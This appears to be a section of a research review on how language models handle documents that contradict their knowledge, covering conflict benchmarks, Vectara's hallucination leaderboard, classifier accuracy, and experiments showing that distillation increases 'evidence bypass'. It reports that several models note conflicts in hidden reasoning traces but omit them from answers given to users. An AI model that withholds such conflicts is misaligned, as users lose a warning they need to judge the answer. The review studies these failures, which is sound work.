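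Whether a model follows a document that contradicts a fact appears to depend more on how well the model can recall the fact than on whether it thinks before answering. Jeripity Venkata's earlier work found that models tend to follow a false document about an obscure subject but resist one about a famous subject. Three of the four distilled models in the multi-document test could answer fewer questions from memory than the models they started from. That could make them more likely to follow a false passage, but nobody has tested this.

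Jeripity Venkata also compared the explanations models gave for opposite answers. In 71 cases, a model followed the document in the conversation but rejected it when told to use its own knowledge, or did the reverse. The two explanations had an average similarity score of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.14 for unrelated explanations. For example, Claude gave the same facts about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki both times, but accepted a document calling him a politician only once.

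This suggests that a reader could not predict the answer from most of the explanation. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning had no influence, because the similarity score depends heavily on subject matter, and one sentence about which source to trust can reverse a conclusion while barely changing the score. Only three of the pairs came from R1.

### Whether the model mentions the conflict

In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) examined whether models tell the user about a conflict. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. From 150 questions on psychology, economics and health, they kept 86 that suited the design and that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then had a language model write an encyclopaedia-style article supporting a wrong answer. They also used questions from FaithEval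 and the older ConflictQA.

The models chose the document's answer in most cases on every set except FaithEval. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to their own answers most often. The models rejected FaithEval's passages most often, probably because the claims in them are obviously false. A low score on FaithEval may therefore overstate how often a model would ignore an ordinary document.

Only about a third of the answers mentioned the conflict. Models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep their own answer, so users were less likely to get a warning when the model had adopted the false claim. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen noted the conflict much more often in their traces than in the short justification they gave the user, as R1 did with Oslo, while Claude noted it more often in the justification. If a developer hides the traces of the first three models, users will not see many of the conflicts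 those models noted.

The researchers then placed the false documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. When a document was highly implausible, nearly every response pointed out the problem. For the most plausible documents, whose errors a user is least likely to catch, only about a quarter did. The researchers did not test the models with thinking off, so the study cannot show whether reasoning made them more or less likely to point out the problem.

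### Impossible statistics among several sources

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) gives the model a workplace chat in which four sources offer conflicting estimates of a figure, such as a company's customer retention. One source describes a sound method, but in some versions it reports impossible statistics, which the model could recognize from its knowledge of statistics. For example, the source reports a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts, when the interval should be roughly 73.3% to 76.7%.

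Pradhan and Goley measure the source's influence as

(ŷ − c)/(a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the source's figure and c is the average of the others. A score of 0 means the model went with the others, and 1 means it adopted the source's figure.

One paper tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. When the source disagreed with everyone else, its influence differed by no more than 0.03 between impossible and valid statistics, for every model in both modes. A separate table in the paper shows a wider gap for Sonnet with thinking, 0.64 for impossible statistics against 0.72 for valid ones, so that model may have discounted the impossible figures slightly. Thinking made Qwen respond more strongly to a good description of the method, but it did not help any model reject bad numbers.

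All three Claude models identified the impossible interval every time when they saw the retention claim alone and had to review its statistics. In the group chat, they questioned it in only 15% to 29% of their traces, and in 48% to 77% of those traces they still endorsed the source. In one trace, Sonnet called an interval suspicious but then estimated 52% to 55%. The source had claimed 49% and the others about 82%, so the influence score was still between 0.82 and 0.91.

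## Leaderboards that check summaries against their source

Most conflict tests check a single short answer, but a summary contains many statements, and any of them can depart from the document. Vectara, a company that sells document-search software, has ranked language models on their summaries since 2023. In early 2025 it found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote unsupported summaries nearly four times as often as DeepSeek-V3. When people checked a sample, most of R1's errors were true statements that the source didn't contain. Later versions of the two models scored about the same. Vectara's full tables from July and August 2025 include none of the distilled DeepSeek models, so the tables are evidence only about the teacher and other reasoning models.

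### How Vectara scores a summary

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* originally used about 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles. Vectara prompts each model to summarise each document using only what the document contains. A small classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then scores each summary from 0 (unsupported by the document) to 1 (fully supported). Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries counted this way.

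HHEM checks whether the passage supports the summary, not whether the summary is true. The leaderboard is therefore a narrow test of grounding. Every passage has something to summarise, and Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate and lists them separately, so the ranking doesn't show whether a model would detect an empty upload.

### R1 compared with V3

In Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, the company also scored the summaries with the method of FACTS Grounding, a Google leaderboard. FACTS uses three large models as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and averages their verdicts, so that no single judge can favour its own writing. Vectara reported the results for two judges at a time:

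| Scoring method | V3 | R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 3.9% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| FACTS, GPT-4o and Claude | 2.99% | 4.37% | 1.49% | 1.00% |
| FACTS, GPT-4o and Gemini | 1.99% | 3.09% | 1.39% | 0.90% |
| FACTS, Claude and Gemini | 2.69% | 3.89% | 1.89% | 1.39% |

HHEM rates R1 10.4 points worse than V3. With about 1,000 summaries per model, that gap is roughly eight standard errors, far too large to be chance. The FACTS judges also rate R1 worse, but by only 1.1 to 1.4 points. Each of those gaps is about one and a half standard errors, and they are not independent, because any two pairs of judges share a judge.

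OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o show no clear difference. HHEM flags about nine more summaries per 1,000 from o1 than from GPT-4o, while the FACTS judges flag o1 slightly less often. Both differences are within sampling error, and Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes summaries less faithful.

R1's median HHEM score was 0.91, close to V3's 0.93, so its typical summary was about as well supported. The difference comes from a minority of R1 summaries with much lower scores, which pulled its mean down to 0.82, compared with 0.92 for V3. (The standard deviation of 0.06 that Vectara gives for V3 must be wrong. If 3.9% of scores are below 0.5 and the mean is 0.92, it has to be at least 0.08.)

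### True additions

One passage in the test reads, in full, "Weekly Idol. The show is hosted by comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and rapper Defconn." R1's summary called it a South Korean television show, which is true but not in the passage. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* gives three more examples. R1 described the film *Rio* as animated, named COVID-19 where the source only mentioned "the disease", and wrote that police had found a cannabis grow house when the source only mentioned plants.

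Vectara calls such additions benign hallucinations, a category from FaithBench, a dataset of summaries with human labels. To see how common they were, it took 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's, and asked five people to check both:

| | Unsupported summaries | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

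Almost all of the difference between R1 and V3 is in the benign column. The two models had nearly the same number of summaries with more serious errors, even though the selection should have favoured V3, because HHEM had flagged R1's summary and passed V3's in most of these pairs. R1 was much more likely to add background knowledge, but this sample gives little reason to think it was more likely to misstate the source.

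This also helps explain why the gap was so small with the FACTS judges. In a test by Vectara, a judge model using a version of the FACTS prompt agreed with the human labels on only 17% of R1's summaries. People had marked 92% of those summaries as unsupported, so the judge must have passed nearly all of the additions. Agreement rose to 78% when the prompt called for a sentence-by-sentence check. The judges tend to miss true additions unless they are instructed to look for them, whereas HHEM often flags them.

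Adding a true fact that isn't in the source is still a grounding failure, because the reader can't tell which claims came from the document. If a summary of a police report adds that police found cannabis plants, a lawyer may cite the report for a claim it doesn't make. These additions also rely on what the model learned in training, which will sometimes be wrong about an obscure subject or out of date about a familiar one.

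For a casual reader, though, "South Korean" makes the summary better. FaithBench defines benign additions as those that readers find acceptable or even welcome. R1's 14.3% therefore mainly measures how often it ignored the instruction to keep to the passage. Such additions matter a great deal in legal or financial work, but much less to someone who wants to know what a programme is about. The short passages may also have led R1 to add details, since a quarter of them have 42 words or fewer and leave little to condense.

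### Reasoning within one family

To test whether R1's reasoning traces caused the problem, Vectara put them into V3's prompt and told V3 to use them in its summary. V3's rate was 3.3%, compared with 3.9% without the traces. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. The drop from 3.9% to 3.3% is too small to mean much, but it shows that R1's traces did not make V3 add more unsupported material. The cause is more likely to be in R1's weights. Ofer Mendelevitch, then Vectara's head of developer relations, made a similar argument to Semafor, blaming DeepSeek for failing to preserve the model's other abilities while training it to reason.

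Comparisons within one family of models give a better idea of whether the problem is general. These are from the leaderboard of 12 August 2025, with the average length of the summaries in brackets:

| Family | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, first versions | V3: 3.9% (88 words) | R1: 14.3% (77 words) |
| DeepSeek, later versions | V3-0324: 8.0% (79) | R1-0528: 7.7% (139) |
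| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | thinking off: 4.4% (98) | thinking on: 4.5% (100) |
| GPT-5 | minimal effort: 4.9% (84) | high effort: 1.4% (96) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental | standard: 1.3% (60) | thinking: 1.8% (73) |
| Qwen, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct: 3.0% (68) | QwQ-32B-Preview: 16.1% (202) |

Only R1 and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ are much worse than their counterparts. The Claude and GPT-5 rows are the cleanest comparisons because each compares different settings of one model, and in them reasoning either makes no difference or improves the result a lot. Google's FACTS leaderboard doesn't add a comparison of this kind. Its December 2025 results for OpenAI, for example, cover separate models such as o3 and GPT-4.1.

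The gap between R1 and V3 closed because R1's rate fell by almost half in its May 2025 version and V3's doubled in its March version. V3's rise shows that retraining can change a model's rate by several points without turning it into a reasoning model. The distilled models learned mostly from a predecessor of the first R1, so they could have picked up its tendency to add background. Running them on the old leaderboard's passages would be an easy way to test this.

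Length is part of the explanation for QwQ. A longer summary makes more statements, and one unsupported statement can be enough to fail it. If the risk is the same for every stretch of text, a model with a rate of r at length L₁ should have a rate at length L₂ of

1 − (1 − r)^(L₂/L₁).

Tripling the length of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's summaries to match QwQ's would raise its rate from 3.0% to about 8.6%, less than half of the increase to QwQ's 16.1%. (QwQ's summaries average 202 words, so long that they may include some of its reasoning.) Length can't explain the result for the first R1, whose summaries were shorter than V3's. The May version of R1 wrote much longer summaries than V3-0324, and at equal length the formula would put its rate at about 4.4%, well below V3-0324's 8.0%.

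Researchers found a similar effect of length in HalluHard, which tests models in three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, models that reasoned more gave longer answers with more claims, which created more chances for error. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its chat model on this benchmark.

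### The harder test set

By late 2025, many models had such low hallucination rates that their scores were hardly distinguishable. In November, Vectara replaced the test set with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are complex texts, such as the reference manual for a computer chip. The new prompt is also stricter: it forbids inference and internal knowledge, limits the summary to 20% of the passage's length, and gives the model a fixed sentence to use if the text is missing, unreadable or irrelevant.

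Rates rose sharply. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were above 10%. Vectara described these as thinking models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rate was not much higher.

These results don't establish that reasoning makes summaries worse, because Gemini 3 Pro and Flash-Lite also differ in size, age and training, and V3.2 is a later model than R1. Vectara's announcement doesn't compare one model with thinking on and off. On the old set, that kind of comparison showed no harm. The ban on inference could be a particular problem for reasoning models, since developers train them to draw inferences. Vectara could test this by running one model on the same articles with the old and new prompts.

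The rates have not come back down with newer models. CodingFleet, quoting Vectara's figures from May 2026, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 8.6%, GPT-5.5 at 9.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%. Because this ranking compares models from different companies, it can't show how much of a model's rate is due to reasoning.

### Errors in the classifier

The most detailed criticism of HHEM comes from a group that includes Vectara researchers. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares the open version of HHEM with human labels on four datasets. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported summaries that a detector flags and the share of supported ones that it passes, so guessing would score 50%. HHEM scored 76.6% on summaries by older models, 69.4% on summaries of meetings, 64.4% on news summaries from a dataset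 called RAGTruth, and 52.6% on FaithBench.

The FaithBench score is probably too harsh, because the benchmark uses articles chosen from those on which detectors, including HHEM, had disagreed. It is also unclear how far these results apply to the leaderboard, because Tamber and colleagues say it uses the open version of HHEM, while Vectara's page names a commercial one.

They also ranked ten models by the human labels and compared this ranking with the leaderboard's. The two rankings differed on the order of 16 of the 45 pairs of models. A random ranking would differ on about 22, so a small difference between two models on the leaderboard means very little.

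In Vectara's human check, HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries and 70% of V3's. If those rates cover the same 50 articles, HHEM must have missed at least 12 of V3's 19 unsupported summaries. In that case, V3's real rate was probably well above 3.9%, and R1's rate was probably less than four times V3's. Vectara cites the 88% as evidence that HHEM is better than large judge models at catching benign additions, but a detector that flagged every R1 summary in the sample would have agreed with the annotators on 92%.

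Outsiders can't easily check the current leaderboard. Vectara keeps the new articles private so that developers can't train on them, and according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, the classifier is now HHEM-2.3, which is also closed. Vectara sells this classifier and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it benefits if customers believe that leading models hallucinate often. Its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth on the August 2025 leaderboard with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. Refusals matter less for the comparisons within families, because every model in them summarised at least 99% of the documents.

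A test by the University of Hong Kong (HKU) provides a limited independent check. Claude 4 Opus scored 92 for faithfulness with thinking and 96 without, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 84 with thinking and 88 without. GPT-5 scored 100 in both its thinking and automatic modes. All the published faithfulness scores are multiples of 4, which suggests that the test had about 25 items and that each four-point gap comes from a single item.

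### Question answering

Tamber and colleagues also built a better detector, FaithJudge. To rate a summary, it gives a judge model (o3-mini at high effort) other models' summaries of the same article, with human annotators' notes on what was unsupported in each. Its balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%. It can detect small changes. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, it flagged a Grok 3 summary that called a chemical "carcinogenic" when the article had "reportedly carcinogenic".

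FaithJudge is much worse at catching added details that are true but missing from the source. It flagged 322 of the 396 FaithBench summaries that annotators had marked as containing unwanted errors, but only 34 of the 84 marked as containing benign ones. The newer R1, R1-0528, had the fourth-lowest hallucination rate of 46 models on FaithJudge in July 2025, but it may still have been adding background knowledge that FaithJudge missed.

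Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) covers question answering as well as summaries. For each question, the model gets a set of passages and is told to use only those. The overall hallucination rate also includes the FaithBench articles and a task in which the model describes a business from structured data.

| Model | Overall | News summaries | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
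| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% | 14.7% | 9.4% |
| with thinking | 16.2% | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.6% | 13.3% | 5.0% |
| with thinking | 18.2% | 15.3% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.6% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| with thinking | 14.1% | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 19.2% | 13.3% | 6.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.7% | 30.0% | 6.5% |

Thinking left the overall rate almost unchanged in two of the Claude models and lowered it in the third. More reasoning effort had no consistent effect on OpenAI's models either. The rate for o3 was 20.6% at low effort, 17.8% at medium and 18.6% at high, and o4-mini did worst at high effort.

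QwQ again did much worse than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on summaries, with 45 of 150 unsupported compared with 20. But the two tied on questions, each giving nine unsupported answers out of 139. Answering a question leaves less room for background than writing a summary, so a model that tends to add things has fewer opportunities. With so few questions, the test could have missed a real difference of about five percentage points in either direction. The questions were also harder than average, because Tamber and colleagues dropped any for which none of the original six models had given an unsupported answer.

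## Training experiments on what distillation changes

Benchmarks mostly compare finished models, so they rarely show which part of the training caused a difference. Researchers can find the cause by training several models from the same checkpoint and changing one part of the training at a time. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about scientific papers. Distillation made the small student models better at answering from the original papers, but also more likely to give the original answer after the researchers edited a paper to support a different one.

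### On-policy distillation

DeepSeek's students learned by imitating another model's text. In use, though, a student has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, and that text may look quite different from the training examples. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes on-policy distillation as a way to address this mismatch. The student receives a question and a document and writes a response. The teacher receives the same question and document, along with the student's response, and calculates a probability for every possible next token at each point in the response. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

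Let x be the question and document, y the student's response, and S and T the next-token probabilities of the student and the teacher. The standard version in the Yale study minimises the average, over all positions t in the response, of

Σᵥ S(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · log [S(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / T(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)],

where v runs over the vocabulary. This quantity, called the reverse KL divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. It is large when the student favours tokens to which the teacher gives little probability.

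The formula doesn't depend on why the student favours a token. If the teacher and student both give "4.2" a probability of 90%, the loss is the same whether the student found the number in the document or guessed it. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) makes the same argument about models that answer questions about images.

### Changing one fact in a document

Xu and colleagues used two existing datasets. QASPER has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing, and PeerQA has 579 questions taken from peer reviews of 208 papers. For each suitable question, they changed the fact that determines the answer.

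One of their illustrations is the sentence "Ablation reduces F1 by 4.2 points", meaning that a system's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, falls by that much when its developers remove a component. The edited version has 0.4 points instead, and the researchers update any other mention of the figure. Suppose the question asks how far the score falls. The five versions of the paper then have these correct answers:

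| Version | Change to the paper | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 4.2 points |
| Paraphrased | the key sentence has new wording | 4.2 points |
| Padded | irrelevant paragraphs from another paper | 4.2 points |
| Edited | the figure becomes 0.4 | 0.4 points |
| Evidence deleted | the key sentence and those that depend on it are gone | insufficient evidence |

A model shows evidence bypass if it answers 4.2 from the original paper and 4.2 again from the edited one. The bypass rate is

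P(answer to edited paper = original answer | answer to original paper is correct).

A model that answers "2 points" about the edited paper is wrong but has not bypassed the evidence, so the researchers also report accuracy on edited papers.

The prompt requires the model to use only the supplied paper, cite a paragraph for each step, and reply "insufficient evidence" if the paper lacks the necessary information. Bypass is therefore a clear failure to follow instructions, unlike some answers counted as errors in conflict tests.

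No paper appears in both the training and test sets, so distillation cannot have taught the students the test answers. A student that gives the original answer when asked about an edited paper must be recalling the paper from pretraining or guessing. Guessing would often work, because some edits reverse a finding, such as changing "improves" to "worsens", and most papers report that the proposed method improves something.

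### Results for four kinds of training

The main student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a larger instruction-tuned model. The researchers compared the untrained student with three trained versions:

- Answer-only training taught the student to reproduce short answers.
- Training on teacher traces taught it to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning, using only traces that ended in a correct answer. This is the closest to DeepSeek's method.
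- On-policy distillation used the teacher's probabilities to correct the student's own responses.

All three used the same questions, number of training steps and number of training tokens. The QASPER results, averaged over three runs, were (in percent):

| | Base model | Answers only | Teacher traces | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original paper | 49.0 | 50.2 | 51.4 | 52.4 |
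| Accuracy, edited paper | 44.5 | 43.8 | 42.3 | 39.2 |
| Evidence bypass | 20.1 | 23.7 | 29.6 | 35.8 |
| Abstention, evidence deleted | 22.0 | 19.2 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Claims supported by the paper | 69.8 | 67.5 | 64.2 | 57.0 |

A user who tested these models only on original papers would choose on-policy distillation, which is worst on every other row. To measure how far the two kinds of accuracy move apart, the researchers subtract the change on original papers from the change on edited ones:

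(39.2 − 44.5) − (52.4 − 49.0) = −5.3 − 3.4 = −8.7 points.

The 95% interval is −12.4 to −5.1. The same calculation gives −1.9 points for answer-only training and −4.6 for training on traces. On PeerQA, on-policy distillation produced a smaller difference, −4.7 points.

On-policy distillation raised the students' accuracy on paraphrased papers from 48.7% to 51.9%, nearly as large a gain as on the originals, so the students did not simply become more sensitive to edits of any kind.

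The newly correct answers also cannot explain most of the increase in bypass. As a share of all questions, bypass rose from 0.490 × 20.1% = 9.8% to 0.524 × 35.8% = 18.8%. Even if the distilled student kept every correct answer it had before and bypassed the evidence on all the questions it gained (3.4% of the total), its bypass rate on the questions it already answered correctly would be (18.8 − 3.4) / 49.0 = 31%, up from 20.1%.

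The answer-only model learned from the same questions without any reasoning, so it provides the control that AbstentionBench lacked. The model trained on traces had 5.9 points more bypass than this control and abstained 3.2 points less often. The traces therefore seem to do some harm beyond that of ordinary fine-tuning, although the paper gives no confidence interval for this comparison.

Abstention was low even before training, although the prompt offered "insufficient evidence" as an answer. In Nandula's finance test, small models given a similar option used it on at least 77.6% of the unanswerable questions. The difference may arise because full scientific papers are harder to search than three pages of a company filing, but a base model may also need further training before it uses such an option.

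### Questions the student could already answer

Before distillation, the researchers measured how strongly the base student favoured each original answer without seeing the paper. They then divided the questions into four groups by the strength of this prior preference:

| Prior preference | Bypass, base | Bypass, on-policy distillation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 12% | 17% | 5 points |
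| Second | 16% | 24% | 8 points |
| Third | 21% | 34% | 13 points |
| Strongest quarter | 29% | 49% | 20 points |

The increase is larger in the strongest quarter even in relative terms, at 69% compared with 42% in the weakest. (The four rates after distillation average 31%, less than the overall 35.8%. The overall rate gives more weight to groups with more correct original answers, so distillation may have concentrated the student's correct answers where its prior preference was strong.)

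Xu and colleagues use a simple model to show how this can happen. Let u be the student's prior preference for the original answer and v the influence of the document, both in log-odds. The probability of giving the original answer is σ(u + v) with the original paper and σ(u − v) with the edited one, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Starting from u = 1 and v = 2, an increase of 1 in either number has these effects:

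| | Original answer, original paper | Original answer, edited paper |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 27% |
| Stronger prior preference (u = 2) | 98% | 50% |
| Stronger use of the document (v = 3) | 98% | 12% |

Training on original papers rewards both changes equally, because it depends only on u + v. Only an edited paper reveals which one happened.

This argument applies whenever each training question comes with a single document. Meta's document training for Llama 3 probably has the same weakness, so the argument alone cannot explain why a distilled model would do worse than an instruction-tuned one.

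### Varying the distillation method

The researchers also changed one part of on-policy distillation at a time. The table shows most of the variations, again on QASPER with the 4B student:

| Change | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Teacher is told which paragraphs contain the evidence | 57.3 | 47.8 | 22.8 |
| Teacher is shown the decisive passage | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 |
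| Slowly updated teacher | 54.8 | 41.5 | 33.2 |
| Forward KL | 50.7 | 43.1 | 28.8 |
| Forward KL, softened probabilities | 48.9 | 45.7 | 24.5 |
| Only the 25% most uncertain positions | 43.8 | 36.9 | 38.2 |

Showing the teacher the decisive passage lowered the student's bypass rate below the base model's 20.1%, although the student never received this hint. Without the hint, the teacher probably misses the relevant sentence in some papers, so its probabilities partly reflect a guess, which the student learns to copy. The study does not report the teacher's bypass rate, which would help test this explanation. With the hint, accuracy still rose more on original papers (11.6 points) than on edited ones (8.1 points).

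Forward KL weights the comparison by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's, so it penalises the student for assigning low probability to tokens that the teacher favours. Softened forward KL reduced bypass a good deal, but accuracy on original papers was no better than the base model's, so a developer would gain little from distilling that way.

### Training on both versions of a paper

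Annotating the decisive passage in every training document is expensive, so Xu and colleagues propose a repair that gives the teacher no extra information. Their method, Evidence-Paired On-Policy Distillation, trains the student on the original and edited papers together. The student answers from each paper, the teacher corrects both answers, and an extra loss pushes the student to prefer whichever answer the paper supports.

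Let s(a) be the student's average log probability per token for answer a. In the F1 example, the extra loss is

max(0, m − s(4.2) + s(0.4)) for the original paper, and
max(0, m − s(0.4) + s(4.2)) for the edited one,

with the margin m set to 0.2. If the student ignores the paper, the difference d = s(4.2) − s(0.4) is the same in both lines. The total is then max(0, 0.2 − d) + max(0, 0.2 + d), which is at least 0.4 for any d. The student can reduce the loss to zero only by changing its preference when the paper changes.

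On QASPER, the repair kept 85% of the accuracy gain from standard distillation on original papers, with accuracy at 51.9%. Accuracy on edited papers rose from 39.2% to 42.7%, recovering 66% of the loss. Bypass fell to 25.9%, and abstention after deletion rose to 19.1%. Across both datasets and two student sizes, the repair kept 80% to 85% of the gain and recovered 54% to 66% of the loss. The repair was partial, since the untrained student still relied more on the evidence.

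Adding edited papers without the extra loss reduced bypass to 27.2%, but accuracy on edited papers was only 38.5%. That student apparently learned to avoid the old answer but not how to find the new one.

Answer-only training gave better results on edited papers when the student trained only on the originals (23.7% bypass and 43.8% accuracy) than when it trained on both versions (25.3% and 42.0%). This result is harder to explain. Paired documents help to repair on-policy distillation, but this experiment doesn't show that they improve every kind of training.

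### How well this applies to the DeepSeek students

The Yale study tests distillation more directly than any benchmark does, but its models differ from DeepSeek's. The students have only 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, though Xu and colleagues found that neither size consistently had larger losses. The teacher is an instruction-tuned model, not a reasoning model trained to write long traces. Responses could be at most 768 tokens long, while DeepSeek's mathematics examples average 6,094 tokens.

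The main comparison is also with a base model, so it doesn't show whether an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B would have bypassed the evidence more or less than 20.1% of the time.

The training questions were all about documents. They should teach grounding better than DeepSeek's mathematics and code problems, so the loss of grounding is more surprising here.

### Possible causes in the DeepSeek students

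One explanation is that the students inherited R1's tendency to answer. On FailSafeQA they scored close to R1 regardless of size. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. It compares the probabilities that the teacher, the starting student and the distilled model give to each sentence the distilled model writes. A sentence counts as the teacher's if the teacher gives it a much higher probability than the starting student does. It counts as boosted if the teacher and the starting student give it similar probabilities but the distilled model gives it a different, usually higher, one.

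In three distilled models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the two types together made up more than 70% of sentences on average. The teacher's sentences were most common near the beginning, where a model analyses the input and plans its response. A model should also notice at this stage if a report is missing. But the researchers used mathematics and science questions without documents, so they did not observe models failing to notice this.

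In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B students to summarise news, using one of a matched pair of teachers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the 22 shortest test articles, 74% of summaries by the instruction-tuned teacher's students were faithful, compared with 55% for the distilled teacher's students. The students saw only the teachers' final answers, not their reasoning traces, so if the difference is real, a teacher can pass on weak grounding through its answers alone. But with 22 articles, the gap is about 1.3 standard errors, and Chaganti reports it as a direction, not an established effect. The distilled teacher's students wrote better summaries overall.

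Evidence from medicine suggests that a distilled model does not simply inherit its teacher's factual accuracy. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on traces from a DeepSeek-V3 model. The trained model's accuracy on medical exam questions rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, measured by majority vote over 64 sampled answers per question. But a judge model found factual errors in 50.3% of the steps in its traces, compared with 30.6% before training and 17.3% in the teacher's traces. A clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing their source ranked the three models in the same order.

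This student became less reliable by imitating a more reliable teacher. The researchers suggest that a student can learn the form of an expert explanation without the knowledge needed to get each claim right. The effect was smaller in students with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Mistral-7B, which was weaker to begin with, improved. The questions were closed-book, but the pattern resembles that of the Yale study, where more answers were correct but the document supported fewer of the claims.

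A second explanation is that distillation strengthens answers the student already favours. The results broken down by prior preference support this, as do the boosted sentences, which in the smaller models were more common in wrong responses than in correct ones. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes an earlier finding by Goyal and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on answers it already knows makes it rely more on parametric knowledge. By contrast, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that new evidence more easily overrode rules that had appeared more often in its models' training.

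This explanation fits the DeepSeek students' invented answers poorly. When a FailSafeQA question names no company, the student has no stored answer for distillation to strengthen. Distillation may have made the student more likely to answer questions in general, but that is a different change from making it prefer a particular fact.

Incomplete post-training is probably another reason distilled models abstain less. Students trained from base models missed the preference optimisation that raised abstention in the Tülu checkpoints. But missing stages cannot be the whole explanation, because the Llama 70B student began with full instruction tuning and still abstained much less than its counterpart on AbstentionBench.

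Instruction tuning does not always improve grounding either. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on text supplied by the user, and argues that training on these datasets teaches models to pay less attention to such text. Instruction tuning could therefore help a model decline to answer when a document is missing, while making it less likely to follow a document that contradicts its memory.

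Distillation might also damage the ability to find information in a long text. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematical reasoning traces and tested whether they could still find a fact placed in a long text. On one version of the test, HypeNet-9B's score at 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. They argue that this happens because each step in a mathematical trace depends mostly on nearby steps, so training does little to preserve attention to distant text. In the 5B model, restoring the weights that determine which parts of the text receive attention raised the score on a harder version from 65.4% to 76.4%, without further training.

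This explanation would fit the distilled models' low scores on RULER, but it fits poorly with the good results on questions with 80 documents. The experiments also used hybrid models, which have full attention in only a few layers, so damage to those layers matters more than it would in Qwen2.5 or Llama. Restoring the same weights in a DeepSeek student from its starting checkpoint would be an easy test.

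### Closed-book recall and the training recipe

Some researchers argue that the order and kind of training matter more than whether a model reasons. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and TriviaQA. The models had no documents. Some of the results, as percentages of correct answers before and after, were:

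| Reasoning model | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, Llama 8B | distillation | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| DeepSeek student, Qwen 14B | distillation | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| DeepSeek student, Qwen 32B | distillation | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| DeepSeek student, Llama 70B | distillation | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | reinforcement learning | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
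| DeepSeek-R1 | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |

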